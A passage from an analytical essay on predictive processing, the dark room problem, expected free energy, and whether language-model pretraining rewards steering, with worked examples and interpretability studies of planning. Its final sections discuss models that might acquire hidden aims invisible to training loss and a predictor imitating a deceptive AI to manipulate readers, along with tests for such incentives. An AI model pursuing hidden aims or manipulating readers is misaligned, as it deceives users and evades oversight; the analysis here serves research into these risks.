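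Prediction error minimization can even account for people who look for food they don't expect to find. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a 2015 blog post, suggests that someone in a famine may consciously predict continuing hunger while a part of the brain linked to action keeps predicting food. The post calls this a "fossilized or sedimented prediction" that experience can't easily change. Van de Cruys and colleagues offer placebo treatments as evidence that confident predictions can change the body. Expecting pain relief alters responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters change how confident people are. This supports the claim that predictions affect the body, but it doesn't show that they make people go looking for things, because a placebo only changes how people respond to pain.

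The reply works only if the predictions are firm. The creature that expected light 15 times out of 16 would leave the dark room at first. But suppose it learns by counting. Its earlier life counts as 16 observations, 15 of them light, and each moment in the room adds a dark one. After 14 dark moments it has counted 15 of each, so its model gives light and dark even odds, and the surprisal is 1 bit per moment both in the room and outside. From then on, the room is less surprising than outside. If the creature is still there after 224 dark moments, it gives darkness a probability of 15/16, and leaving would raise its average surprisal from about 0.09 bits to about 3.8.

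It therefore matters what keeps the predictions firm, and Sims finds this hard to explain. Sims argues that experience of a shared environment can't explain why different animals expect different things. A cave beetle expects darkness and a bat in the same cave expects to fly out at dusk, though both can learn the cave's regularities. (The animals are only an illustration.) Such predictions must therefore be innate. If the brain merely represents them, it is unclear why they don't change in response to prediction error, as other beliefs do. If they are instead fixed features of the body, such as its metabolism, it is unclear how they take part in the brain's calculations.

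Sims thinks the free energy principle can help, because it does not confine predictions to brains. Cyanobacteria have to keep two chemically incompatible processes apart, photosynthesis by day and nitrogen fixation by night. They do this with an internal clock that runs on a cycle of about 24 hours even without outside cues. Light at an unexpected time changes the level of phosphate in the cell, which resets the clock. On this reading, the clock's built-in rhythm is a prediction, and the phosphate signals an error. The example shows how chemistry can maintain an expectation while adjusting its timing. It also uses the word "prediction" very broadly, and Clark has worried that such extensions over-intellectualize simple organisms.

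### Can the main reply fit any behaviour?

If theorists may assume any prediction they like, prediction error minimization can account for any behaviour. They can always write down a prior preference that gives a high probability to the outcomes of that behaviour and a low probability to everything else. Whether a person leaves the dark room or stays, the theorist can say that the person firmly predicted doing so. Thornton already showed this with robots for different ways of assigning probabilities, and adding more mathematics does not change it.

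Defenders reply that researchers should not choose an organism's predictions after seeing its behaviour. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that once researchers have specified an organism's body, nervous system and niche, and with them its initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. This includes how the organism acts, settles apparent conflicts between belief and desire, and revises its expectations. For example, a biologist could measure the range of body temperatures at which a species of lizard survives, enter that range as the lizard's prior preference, and predict where lizards will sit on an unfamiliar heated surface. The model would be wrong if they sat somewhere else.

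Seth and colleagues instead describe the free energy principle as a framework, not a testable hypothesis, and judge it by how many testable models it generates, such as models of how people move their eyes to gather information. Sun and Firestone think this is a little too clever. They argue that reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the claim that it explains all human behaviour was falsifiable, and so is the claim that minimizing prediction error explains everything mental. They add that neither group of defenders says what evidence should lower our confidence in the theory.

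Both sides are partly right, because they are assessing different things. A particular model can fail a test if its predictions are fixed from independent evidence, but the general claim that all behaviour minimizes prediction error can't be refuted as long as its defenders may respond to each failure by changing the model. In practice, whether an explanation can be tested depends on whether there is independent evidence for the predictions it assumes. Such evidence is fairly easy to get for body temperature or blood sugar, and much harder for dancing or giving to charity.

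Van de Cruys and colleagues list some sources that one could study, including innate settings, repetition and social learning. But to explain a hunger striker, they propose that the person's social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than the signals of hunger. Unless somebody can measure that precision separately, the evidence for it is that the person isn't eating.

Defenders also point out that ordinary psychology can be just as circular. Saying that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably doesn't explain much either. This is a fair reply to a critic who prefers to explain behavior by beliefs and desires, and Sun and Firestone acknowledge it. It is less helpful to anyone who hopes to derive goals from prediction, because they have to show how predictions explain where the goals come from.

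Pessimistic predictions test the theory more directly, because it seems to predict the wrong behaviour. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much on an evening out. If predictions about one's own behaviour tend to fulfil themselves, this one should make the person drink more. Friends they have warned should expect it too, and might even encourage it. Yet people in this position often bring less cash or ask their friends to watch them. Expecting a stock market crash also doesn't make people try to cause one.

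A defender could reply that only precise predictions about bodily sensation move the muscles, and that a gloomy forecast about the evening isn't one of them. Van de Cruys and colleagues do give such predictions a special role in action. This reply answers the counterexample, but it means that most predictions don't push anyone to make them true. To know in advance which ones will, researchers need some way other than watching behavior to identify the predictions that can move the muscles.

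### Hunger and expectation are different replies

Writers often conflate two similar replies to the dark room problem. The hunger reply is that the room doesn't stay predictable, because the creature eventually gets hungry. The expectation reply is that the creature never expected to be in such a state. Sims's account of hunger combines them. It holds that staying in the room would bring bodily signals that are surprising because the creature's model predicts a well-fed body.

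Two hypothetical creatures illustrate the difference. Each feels some level of fullness from 0 to 10 and goes wherever its average prediction error is lower. The learner has no firm predictions, so in each place it makes the single prediction that best fits its experience there. The optimist always predicts a fullness of 8. The errors below are the average distances between predicted and felt fullness.

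| Place | Fullness | Learner's error | Optimist's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside | 7 or 9, at random | 1 | 1 |
| Room with erratic hunger | 2 or 6, at random | 2 | 4 |
| Room with steady hunger | always 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Room with a drip | always 8 | 0 | 0 |

The learner leaves the room with erratic hunger because life outside is easier to predict. So the hunger reply can work without any prior preference, if hunger makes the room less predictable than the alternatives. In the room with steady hunger, the learner stays and starves. It would also stay if its fullness fell by one point a day and it had learned the pattern, which is closer to what Klein describes. Only the optimist leaves the room with steady hunger, because it firmly predicts 8, and that prediction is a prior preference.

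Starving to death is highly improbable for a living creature only under a model of how creatures of that kind normally live. If the learner's model is whatever fits its experience, and it experiences a slow decline, nothing in the model rules out the death that follows. An objection that even the learner should avoid starving, because that state is so improbable, would therefore tacitly rely on the expectation reply.

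Neither creature leaves the room with the drip, which is a simple version of the Homeostatic Room. The optimist would leave only if it had another firm prediction, perhaps about company, or some reason to gather information. But a room could also supply company, and then the optimist would need yet another prediction to leave.

The hunger reply is still partly right in a world full of disturbances. Where noise, weather or other animals keep intruding, a creature without prior preferences may have to act to keep its surroundings quiet, and researchers have trained game-playing agents to avoid surprise in settings of this kind. But such a creature only seeks whatever is easiest to predict, so it would still have good reason to enter a dark room that kept the disturbances out.

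### What specifies the states a system seeks

The dark room problem shows that minimizing prediction error doesn't, by itself, determine which states a system seeks. Two systems can minimize error equally well while one looks for food and the other sits in the dark, if their firm predictions differ. The problem does not refute active inference, because the theory's mathematics allows for agents whose prior preferences lead them to leave the room.

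Later work on active inference supports this. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) observe that researchers have paid little attention to how an agent's preferences should be specified. They add that someone generally has to specify them in advance, because the agents can't learn what they should do. A few agents do learn preferences, including the ones that came to seek obstacles. In the paper's simulations, agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had four moves to reach the bottom right. Of the 256 possible four-move sequences, 6 lead there. The agents had to learn what each move does, and they chose between plans partly by how well the expected positions matched a preference distribution, a set of probabilities specifying where the agent should be.

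The researchers varied only this distribution. Some agents strongly preferred the final corner at every step. Others had a different strong preference for each step, which marked out a path to the corner. All ten agents with a marked path reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. The agents without a marked path took longer to learn and kept making mistakes, though at least six in ten succeeded in most of the later episodes.

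Both groups used the same learning procedure and the same grid. The agents headed for the bottom right corner because the researchers had put the preference there. If the researchers had put it on the top left corner, where the agents started, the same procedure would have favoured staying there, apart from any exploring to find out how the moves work.

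## Whether active inference explains exploration

Seth and colleagues answered the dark room objection partly by appealing to curiosity. The formal version of this reply uses expected free energy, the score by which active inference agents compare plans. If curiosity follows from minimizing prediction error, a predictor has a reason to act even when it has no particular outcome to aim for. But a predictor might lack curiosity too if theorists have to add it separately.

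### The score and a small maze

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split the score of a plan into two terms:

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o, π) ‖ Q(s|π))]

The agent favours plans with a low G. Here π is the plan, a sequence of actions, o is an observation the agent might make while following it, and s is the hidden state of the world. E averages over the observations the agent predicts under the plan. The prior preference p̃(o) gives high probability to observations the agent wants. Q(s|π) is the agent's predicted belief about the state before the observation, and Q(s|o, π) is its belief afterwards. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observation would move the belief.

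The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second subtracts the expected information gain, so a plan scores better when the agent expects to learn more from it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) relates these terms to two older fields, Bayesian decision theory and the optimal design of experiments. The formula uses natural logarithms, so its values are in nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, nats.

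The standard test is a T-shaped maze. Food is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and the other arm gives a shock. A cue near the start shows which arm has the food. Before seeing the cue, the agent assigns each arm a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, it assigns 1 to the arm with the food and 0 to the other, so the divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 1 × ln(1 ÷ ½) = ln 2. The result is the same whichever arm the cue indicates, so visiting the cue provides about 0.69 nats of information.

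Suppose the agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.63, a shock 0.01, and 0.12 to each of three neutral sights (the starting place, a cue pointing left and a cue pointing right). Its first move then scores as follows:

| First move | Preference term | Information gained | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at the start | 2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |
| Visit the cue | 2.12 | 0.69 | 1.43 |
| Enter an arm blind | 2.53 | 0.69 | 1.84 |

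Entering an arm is as informative as visiting the cue, since finding either food or a shock reveals where the food is, but it risks the shock. On preferences alone, visiting the cue and staying at the start score the same. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) reports the same tie for a simulated agent without the information term. The 0.69 nats of information from the cue break the tie in its favor. Once the agent has seen the cue, it can learn nothing more there, and entering the indicated arm scores 0.46, so it enters that arm and eats.

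In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) ran agents through a similar maze 200 times each. The agents with an information term visited the cue and reached the reward every time. Two agents without the term never visited the cue and reached the reward in 48% and 52% of runs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Does curiosity follow from minimizing free energy?

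The usual argument for expected free energy is that an agent which always minimizes free energy must expect to go on doing so, and must therefore choose plans that will minimize it in the future. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument leads to a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future. It keeps the form of ordinary free energy and averages over the observations a plan might bring:

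Free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Here p̃(o, s) is a generative model biased towards the observations the agent prefers. The formulas differ only in their first terms. Ordinary free energy and the free energy of the future use the agent's belief after an observation, while expected free energy uses its belief before the observation. As a result, expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain.

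Millidge and colleagues also show that the free energy of the future includes information gain with a plus sign, so an agent that minimizes it pursues its preferences while learning as little as possible. The same penalty applies in perception, where ordinary free energy favours explanations close to what the agent already believed. In the maze above, the first term is 0.69 lower for going to the cue than for staying put, but the penalty for learning from the cue adds 0.69 back. Both options total 2.12 (1.43 + 0.69 for the cue), so the agent has no reason to prefer the cue.

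The free energy of the future is also an upper bound on the agent's expected surprisal, measured against its preferences. Expected free energy generally is not, and an agent can lower it by learning more without making its observations any less surprising. In their 2022 account of the free energy principle, Friston and colleagues accept that expected free energy "is not a bound" and justify it with an argument from physics instead. In their derivation, expected free energy is the action of a path, as in the principle of least action, and the system is most likely to take the path with the least expected free energy.

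Nuijten and colleagues offer another defence. They prove that ordinary free energy minimization yields expected free energy, plus a cost for changing beliefs, if the generative model includes epistemic priors, one of which gives more probability to futures in which the agent learns more. The proof puts perception and planning under a single objective, but as *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) points out, it does so by building the drive for information into the agent's generative model. The agent visits the cue because its model gives more probability to futures in which it learns, much as a creature leaves the dark room because its model predicts food, and in both cases somebody, or evolution, had to put that prediction into the model.

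Millidge and colleagues propose a third quantity, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. This quantity also rewards information gain and has a clearer rationale. It requires an accurate model for predictions and another model biased toward what the agent wants, so it explicitly separates beliefs from desires.

### Four formulas under one name

Researchers use at least four formulas for expected free energy. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues ask whether all four can be derived from one definition. The first is the formula above, with preferences and information gain. The second and third each add risk and ambiguity. Risk is how far the agent's predictions are from its preferences, and it concerns observations in one formula and hidden states in the other. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that remains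 even when the state is known. The fourth formula combines the entropy of the predicted states with an average log preference.

Champion and colleagues can recover all four formulas if they define the score by risk over observations, though two of them only as upper bounds. However, they find no rigorous justification for that definition in the literature. The definition by risk over states does have a justification, but from it they can recover only that definition itself and the entropy formula, not the formula with information gain.

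The first route also restricts what an agent may prefer. Suppose one hidden state produces a red light 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. No mixture of the two states produces red 80% of the time, so a preference distribution that gives red a probability of 0.8 is inconsistent with the model. Matching it would require assigning the two states "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Champion and colleagues stress that working agents can still use any one of the formulas, but problems arise when theorists treat them as interchangeable.

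Later work by Friston and others finds that all four agree when random fluctuations are negligible and observations reveal the state almost perfectly. But an agent then has little left to find out, so the mathematical case for expected free energy is weakest in the situations where exploration matters most. According to Champion and colleagues, Friston's group grants that the ambiguity term is redundant under these conditions and keeps it in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations.

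### Whether reward seekers need the extra term

An agent can also value information simply because it expects to use it. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) makes this point against the claim that an agent maximizing expected utility would be indifferent to the cue. Suppose food is worth 1, the wrong arm is worth −1, and the agent cannot leave an arm once it has entered. Choosing an arm without the cue is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, while visiting the cue first and then following it is worth 1, so the agent visits the cue even if it has no curiosity.

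The indifferent agent in the table looked only one move ahead, so it did not plan to use what it would learn. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) generalizes this point. An ideal reward maximizer values information properly because it plans around its future observations. An agent that plans as if it would observe nothing along the way undervalues information, and under certain assumptions the information term in expected free energy compensates for part of the resulting loss. On this analysis, expected free energy is a useful approximation to ideal reward seeking.

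Nuijten and colleagues' other experiments are consistent with this. In a maze with random transitions, an agent using the standard version of expected free energy, which scores fixed sequences of actions, went to the cue in only 66% of runs. Their own agent, whose plans could respond to what happened, went every time. In a third task, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, both of which came into view as it moved. Their agent succeeded in 89% of runs, and so did one of the two agents without the information term. The other succeeded in only 4%, because its objective also lacked a correction needed for planning several steps ahead.

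### Novelty, noise and trivia

People often seem to want more novelty than they could use. *A nice surprise?* (Clark, 2017) explains this within predictive processing by combining three ideas. First, the brain predicts the state of the body as well as the world, and structures below the cortex raise the precision of the errors that matter to bodily needs, which changes what seems worth pursuing. Second, exploring a changing world reduces prediction error over long periods. Third, people live in "designer worlds" of art, science, games and technology, which keep giving them new things to predict. For example, after a pianist learns to predict complex melodies, somebody composes music that breaks the pattern.

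Clark considers several alternative goals, including a steady fall in prediction error. This goal fits some evidence. For example, infants of seven and eight months are most likely to look away from sequences that are very predictable or very unpredictable. But Clark argues that for any goal defined purely in terms of information, there is some environment that can subvert it. An agent whose goal is to keep improving its predictions could spend its life in a dark room with a computer that supplies endless puzzles of moderate difficulty.

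Clark thinks people mostly escape such traps because of their bodies and culture, and that social and intellectual history explains most of what modern people pursue. This is plausible, but it gives prediction error a modest role, since the same error-reducing mechanism would produce different goals in a different body or society.

Rewarding surprise directly leads to the opposite failure. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes agents that seek out improbable states because their reward is surprisal. If such an agent is rewarded for the surprisal of what it sees, it can get stuck watching a screen of random static. Suppose the screen shows one of eight equally likely patterns at each moment. Every pattern has a surprisal of ln 8, about 2.08 nats, however long the agent watches, so the reward never declines.

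Expected free energy avoids this problem. Wei writes information gain as the entropy of the predicted observation minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. For pure static, both entropies are ln 8, so the gain is zero. An agent that suspects a hidden pattern may watch for a while, but it has no incentive to keep watching once it has learned that there is none.

But trivia can distract an agent from food. In the maze above, food beats a neutral sight by ln(0.63 ÷ 0.12), or about 1.66 nats. If a sign shows which of eight equally likely songs will play tomorrow, reading it yields 2.08 nats, so an agent that scores one move at a time will read the sign before it eats. With a fresh sign at every step, it would never eat. Wei warns of such distraction and shows that making the preferences sharper remedies it. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents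 expected free energy as a principled way to balance exploration against the use of what one already knows. But the balance depends on how strong the preferences are, and the theory leaves that to whoever specifies them.

### Could free energy replace designed rewards?

In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) proposes building artificial agents that use active inference. Wen argues that hand-written reward functions will hold back agents that learn from experience, and that a drive to minimize free energy could replace those functions. A language model would serve as the agent's model of the world, and the agent would choose actions that minimize expected free energy.

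Wen imagines a laboratory assistant that finds a sample unexpectedly acidic and compares three plans. Measuring the acidity and then adding base slowly scores 0.2, asking a human scores 0.4, and adding base immediately scores 0.6. The assistant chooses the plan with the lowest score, so it measures first. The information term favors measuring without anyone having to design a bonus for it. But the assistant avoids splashing corrosive liquid because its preferences include avoiding spills, and Wen notes that people can build in human values by setting the preferences to match users' intentions.

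Specifying preferences instead of rewards moves the design work to another part of the system. Wei converts between rewards and preferences by setting the logarithm of the preferred probability equal to the reward, and Kiefer remarks that built-in preferences work in practice much like a hand-made reward function. A designer can forget a hazard as easily when writing preferences as when writing rewards. Wen hopes that people will be able to state preferences in ordinary language, which might make the job easier, but a language model that understands such statements could also help to write rewards. Wilson and colleagues expect that, as agents seek more information for themselves, people will have to govern them by adjusting their preferences, which assumes that someone can set those preferences.

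Kiefer points out that active inference doesn't need a separate preference distribution. In some versions, the agent's ordinary predictions, averaged over its possible actions, also serve as its preferences, so the agent prefers whatever it already expects to see. No designer has to write the preferences down, but they lose specificity, the last of the four conditions for getting from prediction to goals. The same thing happened with the simulated agents that learned to seek obstacles.

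## Why training on fixed text does not reward steering

During pretraining, the training that produces a base model, a language model cannot affect its own inputs, so it lacks feedback, the first of the four conditions for getting from prediction to goals. Even if the model gives "boil" the highest probability after "the kettle began to", it predicts the following word from "the kettle began to whistle", because the author wrote "whistle". Researchers call this teacher forcing.

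Training therefore gives no extra reward to a prediction that would make the rest of the text easier to predict if the text followed it. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training consequence-blind, meaning that it never rewards an output for its effect on later data.

### An example with two symbols

In a comment on the essay, Caspar Oesterheld describes a toy case in which one value of the first symbol makes the second trivial to predict. For example, suppose every training text has two symbols, and the first is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the second is always 0. After a 1, it is again 0 or 1 with equal probability. Texts that begin with 0 are easier to predict, so a system that steered would favour 0 as the first symbol.

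Let q be the probability the model gives to 0 as the first symbol, and suppose it has learned to predict the second symbol as well as anyone could. Its average loss per text, in nats, is

L = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q) + ½ ln 2

The first two terms are the loss from predicting the first symbol. The last term is the loss from predicting the second symbol, which arises only in the half of the texts that begin with 1. This last term does not contain q, so no prediction about the first symbol can lower it.

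| Probability given to 0 first | Cost of first symbol | Cost of second symbol | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.13 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 2.31 | 0.35 | 2.65 |

Predicting the first symbol's true probabilities gives the lowest loss. Favouring 0 raises the loss on the first symbol and doesn't change the data. If training replaced the first symbol in the data with the model's own samples, giving 0 a probability of q = 0.9 would cut the total loss to about 0.39, but pretraining doesn't do this.

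Oesterheld's version also shows that feedback alone would not be enough to reward steering. It has a shared part that interprets the input, a first predictor for the first symbol and a second predictor for the second. The training algorithm adjusts the first predictor only by its own errors. Even if the second predictor received the first one's output instead of the true symbol, training would not reward the first predictor for reducing the second one's errors. But the algorithm adjusts the shared part by both predictors' errors. If the second predictor's error could also reach the shared part through the first predictor's output, training would push the shared part to make that output useful to the second predictor.

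### Three meanings of myopia

People who call language models myopic may mean any of three things, which *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates:

| Property | What a system with it does | Does pretraining favour it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive myopia | Never considers what comes later | No |
| Value myopia | Gives no weight to the accuracy of later predictions | No, in a transformer |
| Consequence-blindness | Ignores the effects of its outputs | Yes |

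Pretraining discourages cognitive myopia because the next word often depends on what the author meant to write afterwards. A model predicts a strong chess player's next move better if it works out how the opponent might reply. In an example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the answer to "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" begins with "An" because the next word is "astronomer".

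Pretraining does not produce value myopia because of how the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, works. A transformer processes a text position by position, and a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use the results of computations at earlier ones. The training algorithm can therefore reduce the loss on the tenth word by changing what the network computes at the third. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, the next word is very probably "is", and predicting it doesn't require knowing where the tower stands. Models still retrieve the location immediately, and later positions can use it.

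Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, express this as a sum. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and θᵢ the parameters as the network uses them at position i. (They are the same numbers at every position, but one can count their effects separately.) The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the parameters, is

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

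The terms with j = i reward a computation for helping the prediction at its own position, and those with j > i reward it for helping later predictions. In every term, the influence of position i on position j passes through the network's internal results. No term includes an effect of the predicted word on the text, because the text does not depend on the prediction.

So a model can think ahead and prepare for later predictions without being rewarded for steering. Similarly, a radio commentator can analyze a chess game ten moves ahead and make notes for the endgame without affecting the players' moves.

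Another of Oesterheld's examples shows how preparation differs from steering. Suppose the first predictor has to give the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second has to give the eleventh, 89, but is too small to compute it from scratch. The first predictor could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which puts the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second only has to add 34 to 55. Pretraining does not reward this trick, because the second predictor receives the true 55 from the data and the extra decimals count as an error. Pretraining does reward the part the two predictors share for computing 34 internally and making it available to both.

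### What happens when researchers block the preparation

Researchers can remove the reward for preparation by placing stop-gradients in the attention mechanism. Later positions can still read earlier results, but their errors no longer change how the network computes those results. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports an informal experiment at the company Conjecture that compared four ordinary transformers with four modified this way, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The modification reduced performance only slightly at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The essay gives no figures and cautions against treating the result as strong evidence.

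Wu and colleagues published measurements. They trained networks with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 4.6 million short sequences:

| Model | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| With stop-gradients | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The modified model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, so most of what helped later predictions was a by-product of computing the current one. Wu and colleagues call these by-products breadcrumbs, and they call computation done specifically to help later predictions "pre-caching". They also trained a network only to predict the next word, using the trained ordinary model's results from earlier text. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later words raised the ordinary model's loss on the current prediction by just 0.02. The essay is right in principle that models give up accuracy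 on the next word to gain accuracy later on, but at this model size they give up very little.

Preparation matters much more when a task requires it. In an artificial task, a small transformer received a stream of random numbers and sometimes had to return a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. Ordinary models learned to compute each sine as its number arrived, even when they would rarely need it. Their scaled loss was below 0.1, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for models with stop-gradients and 1.26 for always answering zero. In language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, stop-gradients hurt performance more as size increased, which agrees with the Conjecture result.

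Neither experiment measures steering. The modified and the ordinary models all learned from fixed text, so training was equally consequence-blind for both.

### Planning inside trained models

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside networks, has since found more direct signs of planning. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fine-tuned model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". As Nainani, Watts and colleagues recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the model already represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which ended with "like a starving rabbit". When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

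Fine-tuning might have created this ability, so evidence from base models matters more here. Nainani and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They counted an internal representation as a plan if it encoded a later word and if suppressing it removed that word and changed both the next word and the words in between. Of 60 programming tasks that the fine-tuned model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned too, but sometimes for a wrong word or for two competing words. Nainani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning refined the planning and did not create it. They detected no plan when the fine-tuned model followed the carrot line with a rhyme ending in "a crunchy habit".

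In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring that a plan also make the model produce a context that suits the planned word. They asked Qwen-3 models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when the next word required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less probable, and amplifying such representations helped models that had failed. Base versions did slightly better on this task than fine-tuned ones. But in rhyming couplets the models rarely shaped a line to fit its last word, and planning several words ahead was rare even in the largest model tested on this.

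A network may not use the information that researchers can read out of it, so such readings can make it seem to plan more than it does. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that in the larger models of three families, the coming rhyme can be read from the network's state at the end of a couplet's first line. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. It had almost no effect in the largest models of the other two families, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because they kept using the rhyme word itself.

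Pretraining rewards this kind of planning because human poets plan their rhymes too, and a model predicts their lines better if it predicts the rhyme early. The planning can look like steering, since a model that writes "like a starving" on the way to "rabbit" fits its text to a word it has already chosen, but the reward is for matching what poets write. If poets preferred an obscure rhyme that made the rest of the poem harder to predict, the loss would be lowest for a model that chose it as often as they did.

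Teacher forcing even weakens the pressure to plan. A model that fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a" incurs a small loss on that word, but then receives the correct "an" from the text and continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training in which models must continue from their own mistakes, such as some reinforcement learning, may create more pressure to plan.

### Can a model acquire an aim that training does not reward?

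Training on fixed text doesn't rule out steering, even though it doesn't reward it. The loss depends only on the probabilities a network gives to the training text, and networks with the same loss can behave differently elsewhere. One of them might predict human writing accurately and also have another aim, such as making text easier to predict. That aim would show only once the network's outputs had effects.

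Such an aim could be a by-product of learning to predict people. A network that predicts how a general will respond to a siege needs some way to compare the consequences of different responses. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that many researchers expect this machinery to be non-myopic in itself, especially in a model that can represent its own situation. The network might then come to use the same machinery to select its own outputs by their consequences. This is a conjecture about what large networks learn, and the studies above looked for planned words, not for such aims.

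The usual reply is that a calibrated model can do little to favor words that make later text easier to predict. A model is calibrated if, for example, the things it gives a probability of 0.5 happen half the time. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and one of them would make the rest of the text easier to predict. Giving that word a probability of 0.6 raises the model's loss on the next word by about 0.02 nats on average. It doesn't lower the loss on later words, because the text is fixed, so training pushes the model back towards even odds.

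Smaller biases add far less loss, because the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the bias. Giving the easier word a probability of 0.51 adds only 0.0002 nats, and doing so a hundred times adds about as much as giving it 0.6 once. But biases that add so little loss also have little effect. By Pinsker's inequality, a model whose extra loss over a whole text is K nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(K/2), provided that it writes in the same circumstances as the authors it learned from. For the hundred small biases, K is 0.02, so the limit is 10 percentage points.

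The reply is therefore strong for ordinary text, but weaker in two other cases. The first is when steering is rare. A model that gives the easier word a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 raises its expected loss on that word by 0.51 nats, but if it does so once in a million words, its average loss rises by only about half a millionth of a nat, which training may never correct. The second is text unlike anything in the training data, where calibration on the training data guarantees nothing. A model that could tell its own output from human writing might steer only on its own output, without raising its training loss.

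However, where the loss doesn't constrain a model, it gives no reason to expect one aim over another. A network could in principle acquire a preference for easy text, for difficult text or for text about rabbits, or it could go on predicting as before. Anyone who claims that prediction pushes models towards steering has to explain why they would be likely to acquire the aim of making things predictable. A trained model's low loss doesn't explain this, because a model without that aim can have the same low loss.

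### A model's own aim or an imitated one

Even if a base model visibly steered events, the aim might belong to a character it was simulating. People write to persuade, bargain and set traps, so a model that predicts their writing accurately will produce text that does these things. For example, when a model trained without regard to the effects of its output continues an ambitious politician's speech, the goal of gaining power belongs to the politician rather than the model.

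A model that imitates an author's aims can still have real effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a user who asks a model to predict a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, published a year from now. If the model treats a deceptive AI as the most likely author, it may write what it predicts such an AI would write to manipulate its readers. The training data need not contain any text by such an AI, because a model can infer what one might do. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* relays anecdotes about base models writing stories in which a character produces a magic book and declares that its contents will come true. What the character writes in the book becomes part of the text the model continues, so it does influence the story. Imitation of stories about magic books is enough to explain this steering.

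The same uncertainty applies to models that have had further training. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* proposes that much of an AI assistant's behaviour comes from a simulated character that fine-tuning selects and refines. Anthropic leaves open whether all of the model's agency belongs to this character or some lies outside every character the model simulates.

A test for steering has to distinguish a learner with no incentive to steer from one that has the incentive but behaves as if it didn't. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a 2020 paper, calls the incentive in the second case hidden and warns that changes to the training can reveal it. One of the paper's tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the system's reward now and raises it at the next step, so a system that maximizes only its present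 reward should never cooperate.

The test suits learning algorithms better than finished language models. If researchers explain the game in a prompt and the model cooperates, it may just be continuing the text as a far-sighted person would. They could instead fine-tune the model on the game and reward each step separately. Cooperation would then be harder to attribute to imitation, but the fine-tuning would have changed the model they wanted to test. The model's pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the game.

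A bias that stays the same across very different characters would be more informative evidence. If a model made a gambler, a diarist and a speaker of an invented language all drift towards the same outcome, more often than comparable people in its training data do, imitation would be a less likely explanation. Poor training could still cause this drift, for example by making the model overuse common phrases. To check, researchers could change what the outputs lead to, as in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, and give the model information about the change. A drift caused by poor training should stay the same, whereas a model with its own aim should switch to outputs that now serve that aim.

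## What happens when a predictor runs on its own output

A language model's predictions never change its training text, but when the model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* argues that people debating language models often confuse training with generation.

A model that generates text therefore has feedback, the first of the four conditions for prediction to lead to goals. But it lacks selection, because nothing adjusts its outputs according to the prediction error that follows. Its parameters are fixed after training, and training never rewarded it for influencing its later inputs.

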